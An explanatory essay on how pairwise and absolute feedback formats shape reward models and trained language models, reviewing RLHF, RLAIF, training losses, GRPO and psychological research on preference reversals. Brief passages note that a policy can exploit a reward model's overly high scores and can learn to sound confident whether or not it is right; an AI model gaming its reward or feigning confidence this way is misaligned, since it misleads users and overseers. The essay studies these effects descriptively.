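# Do pairwise and absolute feedback instill different values in trained models?

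## What are pairwise and absolute feedback, and how does each train a model?

Pairwise and absolute feedback are two ways to judge a language model's answers in order to train it. In pairwise feedback, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. In absolute feedback, the judge gives one answer a score or label on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7 or thumbs up or down. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) point out in *Peering Through Preferences* that scores measure how good an answer is but are hard to decide on for complex requests, such as a Shakespearean poem about roses and a lake. Comparisons are easier to make, but they don't show how much better the chosen answer is. The choice of method may affect what a model learns to favour, since people can prefer one option when they compare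 two side by side and the other when they judge each alone.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is "Three to four days, in a closed container." Answer B gives the same figure, adds that the rice should cool quickly before it goes in, and ends with a cheerful line about enjoying the leftovers. A judge who sees both will probably notice the extra advice and the warmth, because that is where the answers differ, and may well pick B. If the judge instead sees A alone and scores it from 1 to 7, A gets a 6 because it is correct and addresses the question. B, scored alone on another day, might also get a 6. The two answers would then have the same score, even if the judge preferred B when comparing them.

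### From answers to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training a language model to follow requests, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, with pairwise feedback. The team started from GPT-3, which could only continue text, and tuned it on example answers written by hired labellers. They then sampled between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked the answers, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. The team trained the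 reward model on these pairs. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word.

In the last step, the model being trained (the policy) generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy's word probabilities close to those of the model it started from. Without this penalty, a policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

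Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a language model. Lower cost is a large part of its appeal. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more and one AI judgement less than a cent. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether the cheaper labels produce a worse model. For summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained on neither kind of feedback 71% of the time. They preferred the policy trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

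Lee and colleagues also ran RLAIF in both formats. In the standard version, the AI judge saw two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each being better. The order of the answers swayed the judge, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these probabilities. The direct version had no reward model. The judge rated a single answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so an even split between 7 and 8 became 7.5. They rescaled this number to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

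### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits the data, and training consists of adjusting the model to make it smaller. The usual loss for pairwise feedback comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer wins:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred, y⁻ is the answer the judge rejected, and r(x, y) is the number the reward model gives to answer y. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural.

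The formula follows from Bradley and Terry's assumption that each competitor has a strength and that its chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. Here the competitors are answers, and an answer's strength is e raised to the power of its reward. With two answers, the first one's share is σ of its reward minus the second's. Fitting the reward model means making the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability.

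Suppose the judge preferred answer B about the rice, and the reward model gives B a 2 and A a 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had put A ahead by the same margin, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push B's reward up and A's down. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, this is why the loss needs no absolute labels. It is also why the InstructGPT team had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

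For absolute feedback, the standard choice is squared error. Bansal and colleagues use this form:

loss = ( σ(f(x, y)) − a′ )²

Again x is the prompt, but there is only one answer, y. The reward model's raw output is f(x, y), and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The judge's score, rescaled to the same range, is a′. For example, a score on a scale of 1 to 7 can be rescaled by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a 6 becomes 0.83. If the reward model's squeezed output is 0.60, the loss is the square of 0.23, or about 0.05. The loss is zero only when the output equals the rescaled score, and it is the same for equal errors above and below that score. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such target and keeps falling as the raw output for the preferred answer rises further above the raw output for the other.

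A developer can train a reward model on labels such as thumbs up or down by applying an ordinary yes-or-no classification loss to each answer, without pairing answers (*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, 2024).

Whichever loss a developer chooses, the resulting reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns one number. Even a reward model trained only on comparisons scores each answer separately when it is used.

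### How the reward changes the answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Bansal and colleagues used this method to compare the two kinds of feedback. Lambert stresses that best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. If a developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers, the method becomes rejection sampling.

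Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does change the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, describes sampling a group of answers to the same question (64 in that project) and scoring all of them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

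This step compares answers with one another even when a judge has scored each one alone. Four answers with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four answers with rewards of 5, 6, 6 and 7 get the same advantages, so the update does not depend on the second group being much better. Best-of-n also compares answers within a group, but more crudely, since only the top place counts. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group calculation as a good match for reward models, which developers typically train on comparisons.

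### What "format" can mean

So far "format" has covered three choices. The first is whether the judge sees the answers together, which psychologists call joint evaluation, or alone, which they call separate evaluation. The second is the response scale, meaning what the judge has to produce. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a choice between two answers, a numerical score, a ranking and a binary label. The third is the training loss. By convention, "pairwise" suggests two answers, a choice and a Bradley-Terry loss, while "absolute" suggests one answer, a score and squared error. But developers can combine these choices in other ways, and several teams have.

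The most common way to mix the two kinds of feedback is to score answers side by side. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators a prompt with two answers. The annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The scores count as absolute feedback, but the annotators could see the other answer while giving them. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large dataset of AI judgements, GPT-4 rated overall quality one answer at a time but scored four answers together on particular aspects. *UltraFeedback* recommends scoring answers together because seeing the other answers may keep the judge's standards consistent.

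Developers can also convert scores into pairs. If one answer has a 5 and another a 4, the first becomes "preferred" and the second "rejected". Bansal and colleagues did this with scores for answers shown alone, to check them against direct comparisons. Converted pairs are not equivalent to direct comparisons. When Wang and colleagues converted scores for answers shown side by side, the pairs made comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that annotators have different expectations when scoring than when comparing, and note that two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable.

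| How the answers appear | Response scale | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Choice | Bradley-Terry | Bansal and colleagues, comparisons |
| Alone | Score, 1 to 7 | Squared error | Bansal and colleagues, scores |
| Together | Score for each, 1 to 5 | Squared error | Wang and colleagues |
| Together | Scores converted into pairs | Bradley-Terry | Wang and colleagues, early trials |
| Alone | Scores converted into pairs | None; used as a consistency check | Bansal and colleagues |
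| Alone | Score, 1 to 10 | None; the score is the reward | Lee and colleagues, direct version |

The data of Wang and colleagues offer a rare way to isolate the effect of the response scale, because annotators saw both answers when scoring them and when choosing between them. The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with the difference in helpfulness scores correlating with the stated preference at 0.90. But the response format still changed the data. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time. Part of this must come from the coarseness of a five-point scale, and part may come from the rules, which didn't let annotators declare two usable answers equally good.

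The loss can also change while the type of feedback stays the same. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to do this. As an alternative, the paper trains ordinary yes-or-no classifiers on the same kind of comparison data, and tests the approaches across more than 12,000 experimental set-ups.

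When Bansal and colleagues tested a model trained on comparisons against one trained on scores, the display, the response scale and the loss all changed together. An experiment like that can show that the combination makes a difference, but not which part is responsible. The psychological findings about side-by-side judgement bear mainly on the display.

### Instilled values and the chain to be tested

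"Values" has a narrow meaning here. An answer has many qualities, such as accuracy, length, detail and tone, and the attribute weight of a quality is how much it moves the judgement. In the rice example, both answers were equally accurate, so accuracy could not separate them. A judge who picks B is giving some weight to detail or to warmth. One can picture the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × detail + w₃ × warmth

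with w₁, w₂ and w₃ as the weights. Real reward models contain no such tidy list. Researchers have to infer the weights, for instance by rewriting an answer so that only its tone changes and recording how far the reward moves. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, makes the same point from the other side: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's own culture all end up compressed into a single number, and training then optimises hard against that number.

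Some of the weights will be unintended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to such labels would put a positive weight on sounding sure, and a policy trained on that reward model could come to sound sure whether or not it was right. Confidence would then be an instilled value. Instilled values are the attribute weights that show up in the trained model's answers, meaning the qualities those answers systematically favour because of the feedback. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model cares about those qualities.

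The format of feedback can change the values a model learns only if it changes the reward model and that change leads the policy to write different answers. The reward model could change because judges weigh qualities differently when they compare answers than when they score them. The loss used to train the reward model could also introduce a difference, even if the judges were perfectly consistent.

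The effect can disappear at any stage. Random disagreement among judges may obscure a small shift in how much weight they give each quality. A reward model may learn to favour warmth, but if all the policy's sampled answers are equally warm, neither best-of-n nor GRPO can select for warmth. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits how much the reward can change the policy.

Outsiders can study the judgements themselves with little more than a set of answers and some human or AI judges. Studying how those judgements affect a model's behaviour is harder, because companies rarely release their preference data together with the instructions they gave to annotators. Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as "largely unaudited".

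## Why do people prefer one option side by side and another on its own?

A preference reversal occurs when people prefer A to B if asked one way and B to A if asked another. From around 1970, psychologists produced reversals by changing the question, for example from "which would you take?" to "what price would you put on each?" Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago later kept the question the same and changed only whether people saw the options together or separately.

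Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Each student received one of three questionnaires at random. The first described both dictionaries, the second described only A, as the one music dictionary in the shop, and the third described only B. All three asked what the student would pay for each dictionary described, so the response scale was the same.

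Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $19 for A and $27 for B. Students who saw only one offered $24 for A and $20 for B. The $4 gap between the two groups who saw one dictionary is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten). But the test of a reversal is whether the gap changes with the display:

change = (A − B, seen together) − (A − B, seen alone) = (19 − 27) − (24 − 20) = −12

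Hsee divided this change by its standard error, which depends on the spread of the answers and the size of the three groups. The change was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee explains this by evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given level of a quality is good or bad without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its cover and pays more for an intact one. Someone who sees both can tell that B has twice as many entries, even without knowing what number is typical, so the entry count now affects the price they would pay. The comparison adds little to their judgment of the cover, which was already easy to evaluate. If buyers care enough about entries, they will pay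 more for B than for A.

The weight on entries is close to zero in separate evaluation and rises in joint evaluation. A reversal requires a trade-off between a quality that is hard to judge alone and one that is easy to judge alone. The hard quality must also matter enough for its extra weight to change the winner. The hypothesis therefore makes the testable prediction that, in a reversal, the option that wins side by side is always the one that is better on the hard quality.

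Hsee tested this with two candidates for a programming job that required a language called KY. Both had computer science degrees from the University of Illinois at Chicago. One had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The 112 participants studied at the same university, so they knew what its grades meant. Those who saw one candidate also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly they understood what each number meant. The ratings were 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY programs.

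The salary offers matched Hsee's prediction. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of the field, gives the averages. People who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if that candidate had high grades and $26,800 if the candidate had more experience. People who saw both offered $31,200 to the candidate with high grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience. The side-by-side gap was small and could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two displays was again significant. Both qualities were numbers here, which rules out the explanation that the dictionary result came only from contrasting a number with a yes-or-no defect.

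A quality can be hard to evaluate even when its value is precise and everyone understands it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who knows that a hotel room costs $50 but may not know whether that is a good price there. The difficulty also depends on who is judging. An admissions officer can interpret a business school entrance exam score that means nothing to someone else.

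### Changing what people know

If the reversal happens because judges know too little about a quality, giving them information about it should remove the reversal. Hsee and colleagues first predicted how different kinds of information would affect judgements of one option on its own. A judge who knows only that higher is better should give nearly the same rating to every value. A judge who also knows the average should separate values above it from values below it, but make few distinctions within each group. A judge who knows the best and worst possible values can tell where any value falls between them.

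To check this, they asked 294 students to rate the college potential of a foreign applicant called Jane from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an invented exam and received one of three kinds of information about it. The average ratings were:

| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
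| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range was 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

With no information, students' ratings of the four scores did not differ significantly. With the average, students rated the top two scores differently from the bottom two but did not reliably distinguish the scores within each pair. With the range, the ratings of all four scores differed significantly from one another. The same 300-point difference changed the rating by 0.7 with no information and by more than 5 with the range.

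In the 1996 paper, Hsee had already used information to create and remove reversals. In one experiment, TV A scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, while TV B scored 40 and 18. When the 98 participants knew only that higher numbers were better, both qualities were hard to judge and there was no reversal. Hsee then told them that the warranty number meant months. With the warranty now easy to judge, people who saw one television offered more for B, and people who saw both still offered more for A. The preference for B was not significant on its own (p = 0.12). Everyone had also already priced the same televisions once, without the explanation.

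A second experiment avoided the order problem by giving the two kinds of information to different people. The 202 participants priced CD players that differed in how many discs they held and in total harmonic distortion, a measure of sound quality for which lower is better. Few students know what counts as a good distortion figure. Half the participants received no help judging it, and half learned that distortion in players on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst).

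| What people knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Only that lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

People who weren't told the range preferred the 20-disc player when they saw only one player and the 5-disc player when they saw both. People who were told the range preferred the 5-disc player either way. Most of the change came from the 20-disc player, whose price when seen alone fell from $256 to $177 once people could tell that its distortion was near the worst on the market. One sentence of background information had much the same effect as showing people the second player. This result is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the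 players, the response scale and the importance of sound quality all stayed the same.

### When less is better

In the dictionary and programmer studies, a reasonable person could prefer either option. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) looked for cases in which one option was plainly worth more but was rated lower when people saw each option alone. In the first study, 83 students imagined receiving a farewell gift from a friend. Some read about a $55 wool coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500, and others about a $45 wool scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50. On a scale from 0 to 6, students rated the scarf-giver's generosity at 5.63 and the coat-giver's at 5.00.

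Hsee argues that people do not know whether $45 or $55 is a lot to spend on a gift, but can easily tell that the $45 scarf is near the top of its price range and the $55 coat is near the bottom. Hsee's answer to the objection that a good scarf may be more useful than a cheap coat is that the question was about the giver's generosity, which should depend on what the gift cost.

The next experiment avoided this objection by using the same product for both options. Sixty-nine students imagined buying ice cream on a Chicago beach. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other served 7 ounces in an overflowing 5-ounce cup. Students who saw one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Those who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. Hsee repeated the study with 98 other students, using life-size drawings with no measurements, and filled the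 larger cup to the brim. Even without a partly empty cup, students still offered more for the smaller serving when they saw only one ($2.23 versus $1.80) and less when they saw both ($1.81 versus $2.02).

In the last study, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller set and $32.03 for the larger.

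Hsee points out that nobody in these studies knowingly chose less over more. People who saw the overflowing cup did not know about the other one, so they compared the ice cream with the nearest reference available, the cup itself. Hsee expected that someone in the ice cream trade, who knows what 7 ounces is worth, would be less likely to be swayed by the cup, but the experiments included no such people.

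### How widely the reversal appears

In their review, Hsee and colleagues found similar reversals well beyond shopping. In one experiment, the options were two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People preferred the first candidate when they saw both, but the second got better ratings when each was judged alone. In another experiment, the options were two four-year salary plans. One paid more but its payments fell each year, while the other paid less but its payments rose. People slightly preferred the higher-paying plan when they saw both, but favoured the lower-paying one when they saw only one plan.

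Preferences can also reverse when the options are different kinds of things. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people about multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly and about cyanide fishing on Asian coral reefs. People who saw both problems thought the cancer more important, but people who judged them separately favoured the reefs. The review explains this using Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, which says that people judge an isolated item against what is typical of its category. Multiple myeloma seems minor for a human disease, and cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological problem. People attach more importance to human health, but this affects their judgements only when they compare the two problems directly.

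Low evaluability can also make people ignore large differences in quantity. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The review also cites research in which students gave higher ratings to lively lecturers with little to say than to dull ones who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness in isolation but lack a frame of reference for how much content a lecture should have. He expected their ratings to reflect content better if they compared lectures directly.

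*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes a pattern across the earlier consumer studies. The feature that is easy to judge alone is often qualitative, such as whether an item has a defect, while the feature that needs a comparison is almost always a number. People also take longer to judge options side by side, and they rely more on quantities and less on feeling when they do.

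### Rival explanations

The first demonstration of the effect is also one of the hardest to explain with certainty. In 1992 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. According to Hsee and colleagues, 75% of participants found the $600 settlement more acceptable when they compared the two, but 71% rated the equal settlement higher when they saw one at a time.

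One explanation is evaluability, since people find it hard to judge whether $500 or $600 is a good result in such a dispute but can easily see that the neighbour got more. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed that people want to reject unequal treatment but feel that they should take the larger sum, and that a direct comparison makes it harder to ignore what they should do. Their proposal fits the dispute well. It explains the programmers less well, because nobody can say in advance whether grades or experience is what one "should" care about. It also doesn't explain why information about distortion removed the reversal for CD players. Hsee and colleagues accept that either explanation, or both, could apply to the dispute.

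A mathematical explanation, which Hsee discusses in the 1996 paper, assumes no ignorance. It supposes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so that the value of a sum grows like its square root. It also supposes that people judge the whole sum when they see one settlement, but the difference between the sums when they see two. When the settlements are seen separately, the advantage of $600 over $500 is √600 − √500, or about 2.1. When they are seen together, it is √100, or 10. The neighbour gets $200 more in the $600 settlement and the same amount in the equal one, so the gap counts as √200, or about 14.1, in both cases. If people give their own payoff twice as much weight as the gap, they compare 4.3 with 14.1 when they see the settlements separately, and choose the equal one. When they see both together, they compare 20 with 14.1 and choose the $600.

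This account could explain a reversal even among people who know exactly what the money is worth to them. It does not obviously predict the CD player results, where the numbers stayed the same and only the background information changed. That experiment shows that differences in evaluability can cause a reversal, but not that they cause every reversal.

*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports a case where it is less clear which quality is hard to judge. In a preregistered experiment, 273 people rated how likely they were to buy candy from students raising money. Among participants who saw only one student, those shown the student closer to the fundraising goal were slightly more willing to buy, with an average rating of 5.78 against 5.33. The preference reversed among participants who saw both students, who favored the one farther from the goal by 5.90 to 4.73. Seeing the students side by side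 may have drawn attention to who needed the money more. A comparison could therefore change what people think they are being asked, as well as how easily they can judge the numbers.

### Do the results replicate?

The original experiments were small. The first ice cream study had 69 participants in three groups. Three teams have since repeated some of Hsee's work with larger samples. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

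Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the scarf and coat study with 7,646 people in many countries. The scarf-giver scored 5.50 and the coat-giver 4.61, a slightly larger effect than in the original. The Center for Open Science reports in *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* that only half of the project's findings held up and that effects averaged less than half their original size, so this is a strong result by comparison. But no participant saw both gifts, so the study confirms the "less is better" effect without testing whether the preference reverses when people see the gifts side by side.

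Vonasch, Hung and colleagues tested both displays with 403 participants in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). Wong and Feldman repeated the programmer study in *Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025) with 896 Americans recruited online, adjusting the salaries for inflation. In the table below, a positive number means the effect ran in the direction Hsee reported.

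| Experiment | How people saw the options | Original effect | Replication effect | Replication by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | Alone | 0.69 | 0.78 | *Many Labs 2* |
| Scarf and coat | Alone | 0.70 | 0.99 | Vonasch and colleagues |
| Ice cream | Alone | 0.74 | 0.32 | Vonasch and colleagues |
| Ice cream | Together | 0.92 | 0.33 | Vonasch and colleagues |
| Dinnerware | Alone | 0.97 | 0.76 | Vonasch and colleagues |
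| Dinnerware | Together | 0.37 | 0.09 | Vonasch and colleagues |
| Programmers | Alone | 1.28 | 0.46 | Wong and Feldman |
| Programmers | Together | 0.38 | −0.05 | Wong and Feldman |

(For the side-by-side ice cream and dinnerware studies, Vonasch and colleagues used a version of d for two answers from the same person, so those replication figures are not strictly comparable with the originals.)

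All the separate-evaluation results replicated, though the ice cream and programmer effects shrank by more than half. The side-by-side results were weaker. The ice cream study again produced a true reversal, but people who saw both dinnerware sets valued them about equally, and the small difference could have been due to chance.

In the programmer study, seeing both candidates did not reverse people's preference, but it did make experience count for more. On an 11-step salary scale, people who saw one candidate gave an average of 4.94 to the one with high grades and 3.89 to the one with more experience. People who saw both gave 4.90 and 4.80. The experienced candidate's average was almost a full step higher in the comparison, while the other's barely changed. The evaluability hypothesis predicts such an increase for a quality that is hard to judge on its own, but this one was too small to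 put the experienced candidate ahead. Hsee's original side-by-side gap had not been significant either.

This weaker result may be enough to affect a trained model. A reward model learns from many pairs, and a shift in weight that doesn't change the winner in one pair can change it in another where the answers are closer. This evidence suggests that changing how answers are displayed is more likely to shift weight than to cause a dramatic reversal.

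### Reversals caused by the response scale

The reversals that psychologists had studied before Hsee came from changing the response scale. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize (say, a 90% chance of $10) and the other with a low chance of a large prize (say, a 10% chance of $90). People often chose to play the bet they were likely to win, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often named a higher price for the one with the large prize.

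The usual explanation is scale compatibility, which means that a quality gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so people give a bet's dollar prize more weight when pricing the bet than when choosing between bets. According to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, this reversal between choosing and pricing remains robust after more than half a century, and it did not shrink when people could compare the bets more easily while pricing them. A lack of comparison therefore does not seem to be the main cause.

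Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a different effect of the response scale in 1988. They described two candidates for a production engineer job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while B scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked A. Other participants saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. If someone wrote 75 for B's technical score, that would imply a preference for B, because B's real score of 78 is more than B needed to match A. The filled-in scores typically implied a preference for B.

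Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. People give more weight to the most important quality when they choose than when they match numbers, perhaps because "the better engineer" is an easy reason to give for a choice. Later work extended the idea from matching to other tasks in which people give a quantity. The prominence effect alone cannot explain Hsee's results, because people could see both candidates in both the choice and matching tasks. Hsee also removed the CD player reversal without changing which quality was more important.

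People can favour different options when choosing than when rating, even if they see the same options together. Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson showed people several products at once and varied only how they responded. People who chose tended to take a cheap, lesser-known product, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave. People who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson suggest that choosing favours qualities that are easy to compare, such as price, while rating favours qualities that are meaningful on their own, such as brand. Telling people the range of microwave prices did not remove the reversal. Hsee and colleagues note that most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, and conclude that the reversal is a separate effect from evaluability.

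Not all numerical responses differ from choices. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, found that people offered more money for practical goods but chose goods that gave pleasure, and that ratings of attractiveness followed the same pattern as choices. A score for the quality of an answer is more like an attractiveness rating than a price, so findings about prices may not apply to it.

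Some effects of the response scale have also failed to replicate. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that an option with striking good and bad points could be both chosen and rejected more often than an average one. He again explained this by compatibility, since good points seem more relevant to choosing and bad points to rejecting. *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021) repeated these experiments with 1,026 people and found almost no overall effect (−0.01). *Many Labs 2* had earlier failed to reproduce one of them.

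### Why pairwise and absolute feedback differ in both ways

Switching from pairwise choices to separate scores changes how many options people see at once and how they respond. The dispute study changed both, since participants chose between two settlements in one condition and rated them one at a time in the other. So we can't tell from its 75% and 71% figures how much of the reversal came from seeing the settlements together and how much from choosing between them.

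To isolate the effect of seeing options side by side, an experimenter has to ask the same question whether people see one option or two, as Hsee did by always asking for a price. With AI answers, this would mean collecting the same 1-to-7 score from judges who see one answer and from judges who see two. To isolate the effect of asking for a score rather than a choice, an experimenter can show everyone two answers and ask for both kinds of judgment, as Wang and colleagues did.

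Showing two answers together and requiring a choice may have effects that reinforce each other or cancel out. If the most important quality is hard to judge when an answer is seen alone, both changes should increase its weight. If that quality is easy to judge alone, seeing two answers mainly increases the weight of a competing quality, while having to choose increases the weight of the most important one. An experiment that changed both the display and the scale could then find no difference between the formats, even though each change had an effect.

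Separate evaluation is also a matter of degree. In Hsee's experiments, people who saw one dictionary never saw the other. But Hsee and colleagues note that someone who evaluates several options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. An annotator who scores hundreds of answers gradually learns what range to expect, much like the students who knew the range of Jane's exam. As the work goes on, the annotator should judge each answer less in isolation, at least for qualities that are easy to notice and remember.

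Scores can also change even when the ranking of the options stays the same. Hsee and France Leclerc found that low-quality products looked more desirable side by side than alone, while high-quality products looked less desirable. A judge's score of 5 for an answer shown beside another may therefore not mean the same as a 5 for an answer shown alone, even if the same answer ranks first both ways.

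## Which qualities of an AI answer should gain weight in a comparison?

If a comparison adds weight to whatever is hard to judge alone, then to predict its effect on AI answers we need to know which of their qualities are hard to judge alone, and for whom. *General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extended the evaluability hypothesis to explain when people are value sensitive, meaning they react differently to different levels of a quality they care about. Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 is not value sensitive about the number of birds.

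In this theory, evaluability depends on the evaluation mode, the judge's knowledge and the nature of the quality. People have an inborn sense of some qualities and must learn a standard for others. Anyone can tell that a room is too cold, but someone who has never shopped for diamonds can't tell whether half a carat is large.

Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, describe the three factors as acting "conjunctively", so the effect of each depends on the others. In Hsee's CD player experiment, for example, seeing a second player hardly changed what people would pay once they knew the range of distortion on the market. A comparison should therefore matter most when the judge is a novice and the quality has no natural scale, and least when the judge is an expert or people sense the quality directly.

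According to *When Is More Better?* (2005), people who judge by feeling are less sensitive to amounts than people who calculate. An annotator who skims one answer and scores it on overall impression is relying on feeling, and will probably notice a warm tone more readily than two missing steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge cares about completeness and tone, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 10, answer X scores 8 for completeness and 5 for tone. Answer Y scores 5 for completeness and 7 for tone. A judge who sees both answers perceives these levels correctly:

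X together = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

Y together = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8

X wins. A judge who sees one answer can still sense its tone but has trouble telling what it leaves out, so every answer seems about average for completeness. One way to represent this is to shrink each answer's distance from the midpoint to a fifth of its real size:

perceived completeness = 5 + 0.2 × (completeness − 5)

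The completeness of X now looks like 5.6 instead of 8, while that of Y still looks like 5:

X alone = 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.36

Y alone = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8

Y wins, although the judge's priorities are the same. An extra point of completeness adds 0.6 to the score when the judge sees both answers, but only 0.12 when the judge sees one. An extra point of tone adds 0.4 either way. Tone therefore accounts for a much larger share of the judgement when the answer appears alone.

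The reversal happens only if the shrinking is strong enough. With a factor of k in place of 0.2, X scores 5 + 1.8k when rated alone, so Y wins only if k is below about 0.44. If k were 0.6, completeness would still count for less in separate evaluation, but X would win in both separate and joint evaluation.

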